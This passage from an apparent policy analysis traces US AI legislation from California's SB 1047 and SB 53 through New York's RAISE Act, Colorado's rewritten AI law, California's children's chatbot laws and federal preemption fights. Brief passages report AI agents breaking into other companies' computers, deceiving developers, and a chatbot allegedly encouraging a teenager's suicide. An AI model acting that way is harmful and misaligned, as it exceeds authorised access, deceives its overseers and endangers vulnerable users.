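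The fines rose with the cost of the model. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the most a court could impose was

first violation: 10% of the cost of the computing used in training

later violations: 30% of that cost

For a model that cost $100 million to train, that is $10 million and then $30 million. For a $1 billion model, it is $100 million and then $300 million. The attorney general could also ask for damages or a court order. The text did not require harm to have occurred before a court order, so a judge could apparently have stopped a release in advance.

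### The amendments and the veto

An early version of SB 1047 would have created a new state body to oversee the development of powerful models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). In August 2024 Wiener dropped the new agency but kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models inside an existing department. He also removed the threat of perjury charges and limited most fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care", a more familiar standard in American courts, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe.

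These concessions did not reduce the opposition in the legislature. In late August the Assembly passed the amended version by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Only one senator had voted against the stricter version in May. The industry campaign intensified greatly between the two Senate votes and is the most likely cause of the added opposition, but some senators may have changed their minds for other reasons.

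Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave two main objections. First, the bill singled out models by their size and cost, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. Second, it imposed strict standards on large models even for basic tasks, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings or with sensitive data.

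Newsom rejected the view that California had no business regulating such risks, and agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe. He questioned whether the bill suited its purpose. His first objection was, in effect, that the bill covered too little. The second is closer to a charge of overreach, but it isn't very convincing, because a model used mostly to draft emails may also be able to help someone attack a power grid.

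Industry objected more bluntly. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) described staunch resistance from Silicon Valley, including OpenAI. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), thanked Newsom for the veto and said the bill would have stifled innovation and put California's lead in AI at risk, though it also called efforts to promote AI safety "critical". A year later it took an "oppose unless amended" position on the much milder SB 53.

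### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a working group to advise on how to regulate frontier models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the group advised lawmakers in June 2025 to focus on "marginal risk", the danger that a model adds beyond what people could already do with tools such as search engines. It wanted companies to publish more about their risks and safeguards, pointing out that tobacco companies had hidden what they knew about smoking. It also wanted developers to report accidents to the state.

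Wiener's new bill drew on SB 1047, the European AI Act and the group's report. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The table compares the two bills, using the enacted text of the new one in GovBuddy's *SB 53*.

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Illegal if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | No ban, but large developers must follow their own published safety framework | Dropped |
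| Shutdown | Developer must be able to stop training and all copies it controls | Nothing | Dropped |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Developer need only disclose how far outsiders took part in its risk assessments | Dropped |
| Renting out computing power | Operators must identify customers able to train a covered model | Nothing | Dropped |
| Safety plan | Must meet a duty of reasonable care | Must describe the developer's own approach to a list of subjects | Weakened |
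| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Weakened |
| Largest fine | 10% of training cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | Weakened |
| Updating which models the law covers | Agency issues regulations, which the Board of Frontier Models must approve | Department of Technology makes recommendations to lawmakers | Weakened |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on safety risks | Weakened |
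| Planning a public computing cluster | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Size threshold | More than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million in training cost | More than 10²⁶ calculations, with the heaviest duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Partly kept |
| Public report on each new model | None | Due by the day of release | New |
| Regular summaries of risks from internal use | None | Every three months as a rule, to the state in confidence | New |

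SB 53 also defines incidents much more narrowly than SB 1047 did. SB 1047 would have required developers to report the theft of a model whenever the theft clearly increased the risk of critical harm, while SB 53 requires a report only if someone dies or is injured as a result. Developers would probably also not have to report an AI agent breaking into another company's computers, as several did in the summer of 2026, unless the agent hurt someone, caused enormous damage or deceived its developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe.

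A large developer breaks the law if it releases a model that its own framework says is too dangerous to release. But the company writes the framework and can change it by publishing a justification. The maximum fine is $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold for a large developer.

SB 53 did little to meet the objections in the veto message. It still selects models by the amount of computing used to train them. The revenue threshold leaves out more developers. A company that spends $1 billion on training but sells little would face only a short transparency report, incident reporting and the whistleblower rules. The law also doesn't distinguish risky uses from harmless ones. Lawmakers responded in part by requiring the Department of Technology to review the definitions every year. But the large changes were to the obligations, which suggests that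 Newsom cared more about how heavy they were than about the flaws in scope he described.

The process may also have persuaded Governor Newsom. He had asked for evidence-based rules in his veto message, and the working group gave him a report he could cite. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes him presenting the law as a blueprint for other states.

The bill lost more of its obligations in the legislature. The Assembly committee listed a dozen changes that the sponsors had made "to address opposition concerns". The changes included removing a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and ending the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covered. The working group had drawn attention to independent evaluation, so expert advice doesn't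 explain the removal of the audits.

Despite these changes, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53 in September 2025, and two technology associations joined CalChamber in asking for further amendments. Some groups may not have had time to respond to the latest version. Anthropic, which had lobbied for changes to SB 1047, supported SB 53.

SB 53 was milder than SB 1047 but won about the same support in its final Senate vote. Senators had first passed it 37 to 0, before the Assembly added the duties to publish frameworks and report incidents. The final vote was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), compared with 30 to 9 for SB 1047. Wiener had enough votes for a strict law in 2024, so weakening it mainly gained him the governor's signature.

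### New York's release ban

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum predicted that lawmakers elsewhere would copy it. "So it's not going away," she said in ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act passed in June 2025, less than nine months after the veto. Its Senate sponsor, State Senator Andrew Gounardes, defended it in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025) by asking whether parents would let a child ride in a car with no seatbelt or airbags.

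The sponsors of New York's RAISE Act left out much of SB 1047, including the shutdown requirement, the audits and the rules for computing clusters, but kept the release ban. The text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) forbade large developers to release any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It also required "appropriate safeguards" before release and incident reports within 72 hours. The maximum fines were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same as SB 1047 would have imposed for the cheapest model it covered. The attorney general could also seek a court order.

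In December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing most of this with rules close to California's. Bloomberg Government's *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) reported that her draft would remove key provisions the technology industry opposed. Its reporters saw the draft on December 11, the day President Trump signed an order against state AI laws, so the order can't have prompted the draft, though Hochul may have expected one.

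Hochul signed the original bill on December 19, after lawmakers promised to amend it when they returned in January. Such changes, known in New York as chapter amendments, give a governor far more influence than a choice between signing and vetoing, because she can have a bill rewritten after both chambers have passed it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes the result as largely the California law, with several important provisions left over from the original.

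In the memo she issued on signing, Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This was a fair criticism of the release ban, because the New York bill, unlike SB 1047, did not list what a court should weigh in deciding whether a risk was unreasonable. But Hochul could have asked for such a list. She also described the agreed changes as "certain clarifications" in the memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces in part, but the bill that followed repealed and replaced the whole article.

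The final text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, no longer bans the release of dangerous models or requires safeguards before release. It lowers the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and drops the provision on court orders. It also adopts California's definition of a safety incident, so developers generally don't have to report a stolen model until someone is hurt.

New York's law is still somewhat stricter than California's. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and their published frameworks must describe "in detail" how they handle each risk. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can require further disclosures by regulation. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls some of these provisions a marked departure from California's law. Hochul signed the final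 version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

One new clause resembles an access restriction because it bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without first filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the office's costs. The statement must give the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but no information about the model. The law sets no safety grounds for rejecting a statement, and a company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

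### Colorado's law on uses

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 regulated AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or a home, and it required the businesses concerned to take steps against discrimination. It did not limit who could release or use a model, but its critics made many of the same complaints.

Businesses objected to the broad duties in Colorado's original AI law to manage risks and assess the impact of their systems, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The legislature moved the law's starting date from February to June 30, 2026. Then the AI company x.AI challenged the law in federal court. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026) reports that the attorney general, Phillip Weiser, said he would not enforce it that summer while the state prepared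 a replacement. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that a federal court issued a temporary order on April 27 blocking enforcement.

Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, so the 2024 act will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, conceded that the first "was pretty aggressive" and that he had perhaps been "a little bit ahead of" his time (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). He had invited more interested parties to help write the second.

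The new law applies to decisions in much the same areas: education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and government services. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires a business to tell people when AI will materially influence such a decision. If the decision goes against them, the business must explain the AI's role in plain language within 30 days. They can ask to correct wrong personal data and have a person reconsider the case, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the power to overrule the decision and may not simply accept the AI's output. Developers must tell their business customers a system's intended uses and known limits.

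The main change in the new law is that businesses no longer have to look for and prevent discrimination before anyone complains. People who think a decision was unfair can challenge it. The law also does not cover general chatbots if the company does not market them for such decisions and its terms of use forbid using them that way. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) said that x.AI's case was still pending and might delay the new law too.

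Colorado's experience suggests that the cost of complying and the risk of lawsuits can be enough to make companies organize against a law, even if they don't fear losing a product. Opponents can also keep working after a governor signs a bill. In Colorado, they used the two years between Polis's signature and the law's planned start to obtain a delay, a court order and a new statute.

Similarly, New York lawmakers repealed their state's release ban before it took effect. No company ever had to comply with the strict version of either state's rules. Critics who predicted that the rules would drive out companies or slow innovation may have been right, but nobody gathered any evidence. By contrast, people could see the effects of Italy's block on ChatGPT and the June order against Anthropic.

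### Voters or lobbyists

Most polls on SB 1047 found majority support, including the one that a critic of the bill helped to write, so a public backlash can't explain the veto. Newsom's veto message does not mention public opinion. The California committee attributed the changes to SB 53 to the concerns of opponents, most of them business groups. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributed the rewrite of the New York bill to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger guardrails. The recorded complaints in Colorado also come mostly from businesses.

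Newsom, Hochul and Polis are all Democrats, and so are the sponsors whose bills they weakened or replaced, so party conflict doesn't explain the changes either. Organized opposition was enough to turn governors against bills from their own party. A governor risks little by weakening a popular AI bill when most people don't rank AI among their most important issues.

Three advocacy groups, Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, sponsored SB 53, and labor unions and civil society groups backed it. They couldn't keep the audits in the bill, but it became law, and supporters of regulation in New York and Colorado also got laws passed. Public support for some kind of AI rule may have helped by making it awkward for a governor to sign nothing. If so, voters influenced whether a law passed, and lobbyists had more influence over what was in it. There is much better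 evidence for the lobbyists' influence than for the voters'.

The industry's opposition continued after the laws became milder. It spent heavily against the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the Assembly, even though Hochul had already removed most of the provisions it disliked. Legislators in other states have presumably noticed.

### Whether the strict bills helped the milder ones

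Supporters of SB 1047 can reasonably argue that its failure made SB 53 possible. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom promised that California would not abandon its responsibility, which made it harder for him to reject a second bill that followed his own experts' advice. Wiener could reuse the whistleblower rules and the plan for a public computing cluster. Legislators could also compare SB 53 with a stricter bill. The Assembly committee's opening summary described SB 1047 first and then called SB 53's approach "very light-touch", so the comparison seems to have made SB 53 look milder.

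California might have passed a disclosure law even without SB 1047. The big developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, as the legislature noted in SB 53, so the new law added little burden. The other two states' experience also suggests that a strict bill doesn't have to fail first. New York's strict bill passed both chambers and Colorado's became law, yet both states, like California, ended up with rules that mostly require companies to disclose things. All three settled on rules that governors would sign and companies could accept. These outcomes aren't independent, though, because Governor Hochul of New York used California's law as her model.

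The opposite argument is that SB 1047's defeat permanently removed the strongest obligations. The best evidence comes from New York, where California's milder law, SB 53, helped to weaken the stricter RAISE Act. Hochul could point to a frontier law that a large state had already enacted, and the industry could argue that companies should not have to follow two different sets of rules. A contrast effect would instead have increased support for SB 53 because RAISE was more extreme, but SB 53 was already law by December 2025. SB 53 also stops California's cities and counties from adopting their own new rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models.

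Release bans may still return. New York's legislature took up the ban soon after the veto in California, and both chambers passed it. The draft federal SAFE AI Act would go further than either state bill. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day need further legislation. New York's new office can demand more disclosure without a new statute, though it does not appear to have the power to stop a release. If the disclosures reveal serious problems, they could also make a later restriction easier to justify. It is too early to know whether they will, because California's first public summary of incidents is due from January 2027 and New York's a year later.

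The evidence so far suggests that the strict bills helped to get laws passed, but the release ban did not survive in those laws. The laws are better than none, especially for whistleblowers, who had little protection before. They are a poor result for anyone who thought the ban was the main point, because a company may still release a model it knows to be dangerous if it publishes the required documents and follows its own framework.

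The loss of the ban is also relevant to Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that opponents of regulation were partly to blame for the improvised order of June 2026. If SB 1047 had become law, it would have been in force by then. Anthropic would have had to judge whether the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards made the risk unreasonable. California's attorney general could have sued the company, and both sides would have had to present evidence in court.

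But the alarm came from the federal government, not California, and was about access by foreigners. A state attorney general's lawsuit would not have addressed that concern, and SB 1047 would not have prevented the Commerce Department from using its export powers. Mowshowitz's argument is therefore much stronger as a criticism of Congress than of the governors who weakened the state bills.

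## Limits on children's access to chatbots

Companion chatbots, which simulate a friend, a romantic partner or a therapist, are far more familiar to voters than the catastrophic risks that SB 53 covers. Nearly three-quarters of teenagers had tried one by May 2025, according to Common Sense Media, a child-advocacy group that sponsored AB 1064, the stricter of two California bills on these chatbots. On October 13, 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53, Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064 because he thought it could end up banning minors from chatbots altogether. He signed the milder bill, SB 243.

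### The bill that might have been a ban

*AB 1064* (California Legislature, 2025), a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, prohibited companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behavior. The listed behaviors include encouraging self-harm, drug use or disordered eating, giving therapy without a professional's supervision, holding sexual conversations, and putting flattery ahead of accuracy or the child's safety.

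The word "capable" was a problem because a chatbot composes a new answer each time, so no developer can show that it will never say something harmful. A company could have tested its product thoroughly and still broken the law. The definition of a companion also covered general-purpose products such as ChatGPT if they remembered users, asked them unprompted questions about their feelings and kept up personal conversations.

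A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that the only safe way to comply would be to exclude everyone under 18. For example, it said, a chatbot might give ordinary weight-loss tips to a girl without knowing that she had an eating disorder, and its operator would be liable. The clause on flattery covered putting a child's beliefs ahead of the facts, and the coalition asked what a chatbot should tell a seven-year-old who wants to know whether Santa is real.

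Newsom made much the same argument in his veto message, saying the restrictions were so broad that they "may unintentionally lead to a total ban". He also said that teenagers have to learn to use AI safety, and promised to work on a new bill the next year. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign instead. The industry did campaign hard. According to the Los Angeles Times' *State rejects AI safety laws as firms threaten exit* (2025), groups such as TechNet ran social media ads urging the public to ask for a veto. Both explanations can be true, because the lobbyists had found a real flaw in the bill.

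The legislature had passed AB 1064 by 60 votes to 8 in the Assembly and 31 to 6 in the Senate. Both majorities exceeded the 54 and 27 votes needed to override a veto, but the supporters chose to write another bill.

SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, restricts what chatbots do without barring minors from using them. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, regularly remind minors that they are talking to AI, and prevent sexually explicit material from reaching them. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) announced it alongside AB 1043, which creates a system for phones and app stores to send apps a user's age range.

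### Ballot measures and Adam's Law

After the veto, Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure containing its rules. In December 2025 OpenAI, whose lobbyists had opposed AB 1064, proposed a rival measure that mostly repeated SB 243. Under both measures, whichever got more "yes" votes would prevail. Senator Steve Padilla's office accused the industry of using his own law's language to "freeze future efforts" at regulation.

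The two sides merged their measures in January 2026. CalMatters (2026) reported that the joint version would have required companies to estimate users' ages, undergo independent audits and stop chatbots from simulating romance with children. It dropped Common Sense Media's proposed ban on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk, which was the provision closest to AB 1064. The veto's critics had therefore given up the strictest kind of limit within three months of the veto.

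Other child-safety groups opposed the compromise. Fairplay (2026) and the AI-policy group Encode welcomed OpenAI's decision in February not to go ahead with it, saying industry should not write its own rules. In March, EPIC, the privacy group founded during the Clipper fight, publicized a letter asking the company to withdraw the measure completely, partly because it would have limited families' ability to sue. Padilla also objected that a constitutional amendment would be hard to update.

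The threat of a ballot fight probably made a bill more attractive to business. In *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (April 2026), the California Chamber of Commerce asked for amendments to the new bill but called it "an important step in the right direction". It contrasted the ballot proposals with the legislative process, in which it said everyone could take part.

Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks wrote SB 1119 and named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. His parents allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT encouraged him. Newsom signed the bill on September 10, 2026. The enacted text (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026) is weaker than AB 1064 on the central question but adds much that AB 1064 lacked.

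| Subject | AB 1064, vetoed in 2025 | SB 1119, signed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | No access for minors if the chatbot is foreseeably capable of them | Company must take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of behavior |
| Time limits | None | One hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes them |
| Memory of past chats and push notifications | No general limit | Off unless a parent turns them on, with some exceptions for memory |
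| Risk assessment before release | None | Required for new and substantially changed chatbots |
| Independent audits | None | First due by 2029, with companies under $500 million in revenue exempt until 2032 |
| Lawsuits by families | Allowed | Allowed for actual harm |

If a chatbot detects a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, California's law lets the company either notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. The company must try to notify a parent once it knows that a child has seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reported a stricter requirement, that companies must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

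The fines could be large because a negligent violation carries a penalty of up to $5,000 for each affected child, and a popular chatbot may have millions of underage users. A violation that affected more than 200 children could bring a fine above $1 million, the maximum for a violation of SB 53.

SB 1119 could also lead some companies to exclude children, as Newsom feared AB 1064 would. An operator that keeps minors out avoids most of the law's duties, though it must still check ages and explain publicly how it does so. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s before the law existed. But a careful company can meet the law's "reasonable measures" standard, so it has less reason to leave the teenage market.

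Newsom also became less worried about bans, at least for social media. On the same day, he signed a law requiring platforms to remove "addictive" features for users under 16 or keep those users off entirely. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had asked him to veto it, arguing that the definition was so broad that it amounted to a ban. Newsom had accepted nearly the same argument about chatbots a year earlier.

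### The GUARD Act

In Congress, Senator Josh Hawley's GUARD Act would go further than either California law. The bill, which Hawley introduced in October 2025 with Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would ban AI companions for minors and require every chatbot to verify its users' ages. According to his office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), it would also create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves or others. Chatbots would have to disclose to users of all ages that they are not human and have no professional credentials.

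The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0 on April 30, 2026, with parents of dead and injured children in the room. Few senators would want to vote against such a bill in front of those parents, so the vote is weak evidence of how many would accept its details. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reported that civil-liberties and privacy groups objected to the bill's language as too broad.

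The vote sent the bill to the full Senate, where it faced competing proposals. In June Senators John Curtis, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed the SAFE KIDS Act, which Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes as a framework for safety, privacy and parental control. The House passed its own online safety package that month. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that several senators called the House package "toothless" as a Senate committee advanced four rival proposals, some of them covering chatbots. Legislators agreed that children needed protection, but by mid-November they had not agreed on a text. Mollenkamp's *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (2026) reported that senators still hoped at that time to attach online safety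 provisions to the annual defense bill.

### What polls on age limits measure

Much of the polling on age limits concerns social media, and the results can't simply be applied to chatbots, which teenagers also use for homework. In a 2023 Pew survey, 81% of American adults favored requiring parental consent before a minor could open a social media account, 71% favored requiring users to verify their age, and 69% favored limits on how much time minors spend on social media. Age verification may have drawn less support than parental consent because it also affects adults.

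Teenagers were less supportive than parents. In Pew's parallel survey, 56% of those aged 13 to 17 favored age checks, 46% favored parental consent, and 34% favored time limits. California's SB 1119 imposes time limits by default, although they were one of the measures teenagers liked least. Parents' answers matter more to legislators, and in Toscano and Stone's experiment, protecting children from AI helped candidates of both parties.

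### Britain's age checks

Most British adults wanted the online age checks that now apply to them. On July 25, 2025, the communications regulator, Ofcom, began enforcing the Online Safety Act's requirement that services allowing pornography or content promoting suicide or self-harm use effective checks to keep children away from it. To gain access, adults had to upload an identity document, let software estimate their age from a photograph, or use another approved method.

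Many British users looked for a way around the age checks. VPN apps rose to the top of Apple's British download chart, and the VPN provider Proton reported that hourly sign-ups had jumped by more than 1,400%. These figures don't distinguish teenagers from adults who didn't want to reveal their identity. A petition to repeal the Online Safety Act passed 500,000 signatures within weeks, a very large number for a British petition but only about 1% of the electorate.

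The pollster YouGov found that support for the checks on pornography sites fell from about 80% just before they began to 69% a few days afterward. More than 60% doubted that the checks would work. The drop may be a thermostatic response, or it may reflect people's own experience of the checks. The government responded to the petition by saying it had no plans to repeal the act. Ministers defended the checks aggressively and accused the opposition politician Nigel Farage of siding with predators.

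The UK's Online Safety Act was not written with chatbots in mind and covers only some of them. Ofcom said in 2024 that the act applied to services such as those where users share chatbots they have made, but might not cover a chatbot that talks privately with one person and does not search the web. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Those duties govern what a chatbot may produce and set no minimum age for using one.

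### Privacy, speech and useful tools

Britain's experience illustrates the privacy objection to identity checks, which could attach people's legal names to things they tell chatbots but would not tell a friend. California's approach is to use the age range that a phone or app store supplies, so that each chatbot company doesn't need to collect documents. This is much better for privacy, but the age range will be less reliable if a child uses a parent's device.

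California also lets a company skip age checks if it gives every user the children's protections. Few will choose this, because it would limit adults to one hour per session until the company actually knew they were adults.

The second objection concerns teenagers' right to speak and to find information. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, attacks another federal bill for overriding parents' judgment. The Supreme Court has upheld age checks on pornography sites and let Mississippi enforce checks on social media while a challenge continued, according to Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice Sues Virginia Over Social-Media Age-Verification Law* (2025). But the pornography case concerned material that states may lawfully keep from children, and most chatbot output does not fall into that category. After the Mississippi decision, the social network Bluesky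 blocked everyone in the state, including adults.

SB 1119 addresses some of these concerns. It lets chatbots give children age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying, and it does not require a company to alert a parent if doing so would put the child at risk of serious harm. However, a teenager whose parent won't link an account cannot change the default limits.

The objection that children would lose useful tools persuaded Newsom in 2025. OpenAI wrote to him about SB 1119 that memory helps ChatGPT notice worrying patterns and support learning over time, yet the company supported a bill that turns most memory off by default. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, favors transparency, parental controls and narrow safeguards over age verification and blanket bans, and warns that nearly 100 state bills could produce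 conflicting rules. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies have tried to word state bills so that some of their main products are exempt.

### What the veto changed

The veto of AB 1064 delayed protection. California's Justice Department had expected to need staff to enforce the bill from January 2026. Most of SB 1119's duties begin about 18 months later, in July 2027, though SB 243 filled part of the gap. The veto also narrowed the central rule from a condition on access to a duty to take reasonable care over what the chatbot says.

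*A Victory for Children*, from the office of Senator Steve Padilla, gives the final votes on SB 1119 as 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly. Compared with the votes on AB 1064, opposition had halved in the Assembly and disappeared in the Senate. The new law also requires audits, time limits and risk assessments that AB 1064 lacked, whereas the successor to SB 1047 lost obligations at nearly every stage.

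The veto was only one reason the bill succeeded. The Raine family's lawsuit kept the subject in the news, and their support gave legislators a reason to act that no safety framework could. Common Sense Media could credibly threaten to take the issue to voters, and OpenAI needed to repair its reputation with parents. Newsom's objection mattered because it was specific enough for the sponsors to fix. Once they had replaced "not foreseeably capable" with "reasonable measures", companies that still opposed the bill could no longer say that it would force them to block teenagers from their chatbots.

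## Congress and the White House, 2025 to 2026

The first national dispute over whether federal AI policy went too far was about limits on regulators rather than on models. In the spring of 2025, House Republicans added a clause to President Trump's budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Opponents thought the clause went further than its purpose required and took a decision away from the people entitled to make it. Critics of the June 2026 order raised similar objections.

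### The attempt to stop the states

The House passed the budget bill by 215 votes to 214 on May 22, 2025. Members were voting on taxes and spending for the whole government, so the count is a very poor measure of support for the AI clause. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted yes, said afterward that she had not known about the clause and would have opposed the bill because of it.

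In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, tied the clause to federal broadband money, so states that regulated AI risked losing some of it. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a fellow Republican, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz but then abandoned it, arguing that Congress should not stop states from protecting their citizens until it had passed its own protections. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment removing the clause. Cruz voted for removal once he had clearly lost, so the margin exaggerates how united the senators were.

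Within five months, supporters of preemption tried again through the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that they failed again. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called the measure "controversial" and said that both sides were "kind of dug in". The article also cites a Forbes account of a $150 million lobbying fight. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group funded largely by donors who worry about AI safety, was one of the main defenders of state laws.

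President Trump then acted alone, issuing an executive order on December 11, 2025. Because a president cannot repeal state laws, he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered burdensome. He also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states, and asked for a federal law that would override state AI laws except those on child safety.

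Preemption has little public support, at 16% in a June 2026 poll. The other 84% were not necessarily all opposed, because many people answer "not sure" when a pollster asks about the division of power between Washington and the states. Wording probably matters a good deal too, since replacing fifty sets of rules with one sounds better than stopping states from protecting children. But in Toscano and Stone's experiment, Republican candidates who backed limits on state laws lost support in the most pro-Trump states, which suggests that the policy is a political liability even for the president's own party.

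Sponsors kept reviving preemption anyway, and each time they offered more in return:

| Proposal | What states would lose | For how long | New federal duties for AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, May 2025 | Enforcement of most AI laws | 10 years | None |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating" how companies develop models | 3 years | Disclosure, incident reports, outside audits |
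| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | No limit stated | The same, with stronger audits and emergency shutdown orders |

Site-blocking bills followed a similar course after 2012, returning with narrower powers and more safeguards, but that took thirteen years. Preemption went through three versions in fourteen months, partly because the industry kept asking for it and the president sided with the industry.

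### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the 2025 moratorium and spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a new bill. He persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her. His office's announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), is dated June 4, eight days before the government's order to Anthropic. The order changed how people read the draft but cannot have inspired it.

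The draft would have restricted access very little. It would have required companies building frontier models to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and let licensed outside organizations review their precautions. Some of the wording came almost unchanged from California's SB 53.

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) makes a careful case both for and against the draft. Bullock thought a federal agency could do what the states could not, because it could write detailed regulations. He pointed out that Elon Musk's xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only in general terms, and the state has no realistic way to demand more. Illinois passed a law requiring audits, but the AI company chooses and pays the auditor, so auditors have a reason to compete by causing the least trouble. The draft would have let the Commerce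 Department set minimum standards for frameworks and revoke auditors' licenses.

Bullock still concluded that Congress should not pass the draft as written, mainly because of preemption. No earlier federal statute had used the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody could predict how judges would apply it, and he expected them to strike down other state laws besides the three on catastrophic risk. He also found that the draft did not clearly require companies to fix problems that auditors identified, and that it protected employees who reported lawbreaking but not those who reported dangers that broke no law.

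The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition to the draft bill from industry, civil society and labor groups. According to the newspaper, Trahan's office confirmed that the draft would override a California law requiring companies to summarize their training data. Roll Call quoted a safety group as saying the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

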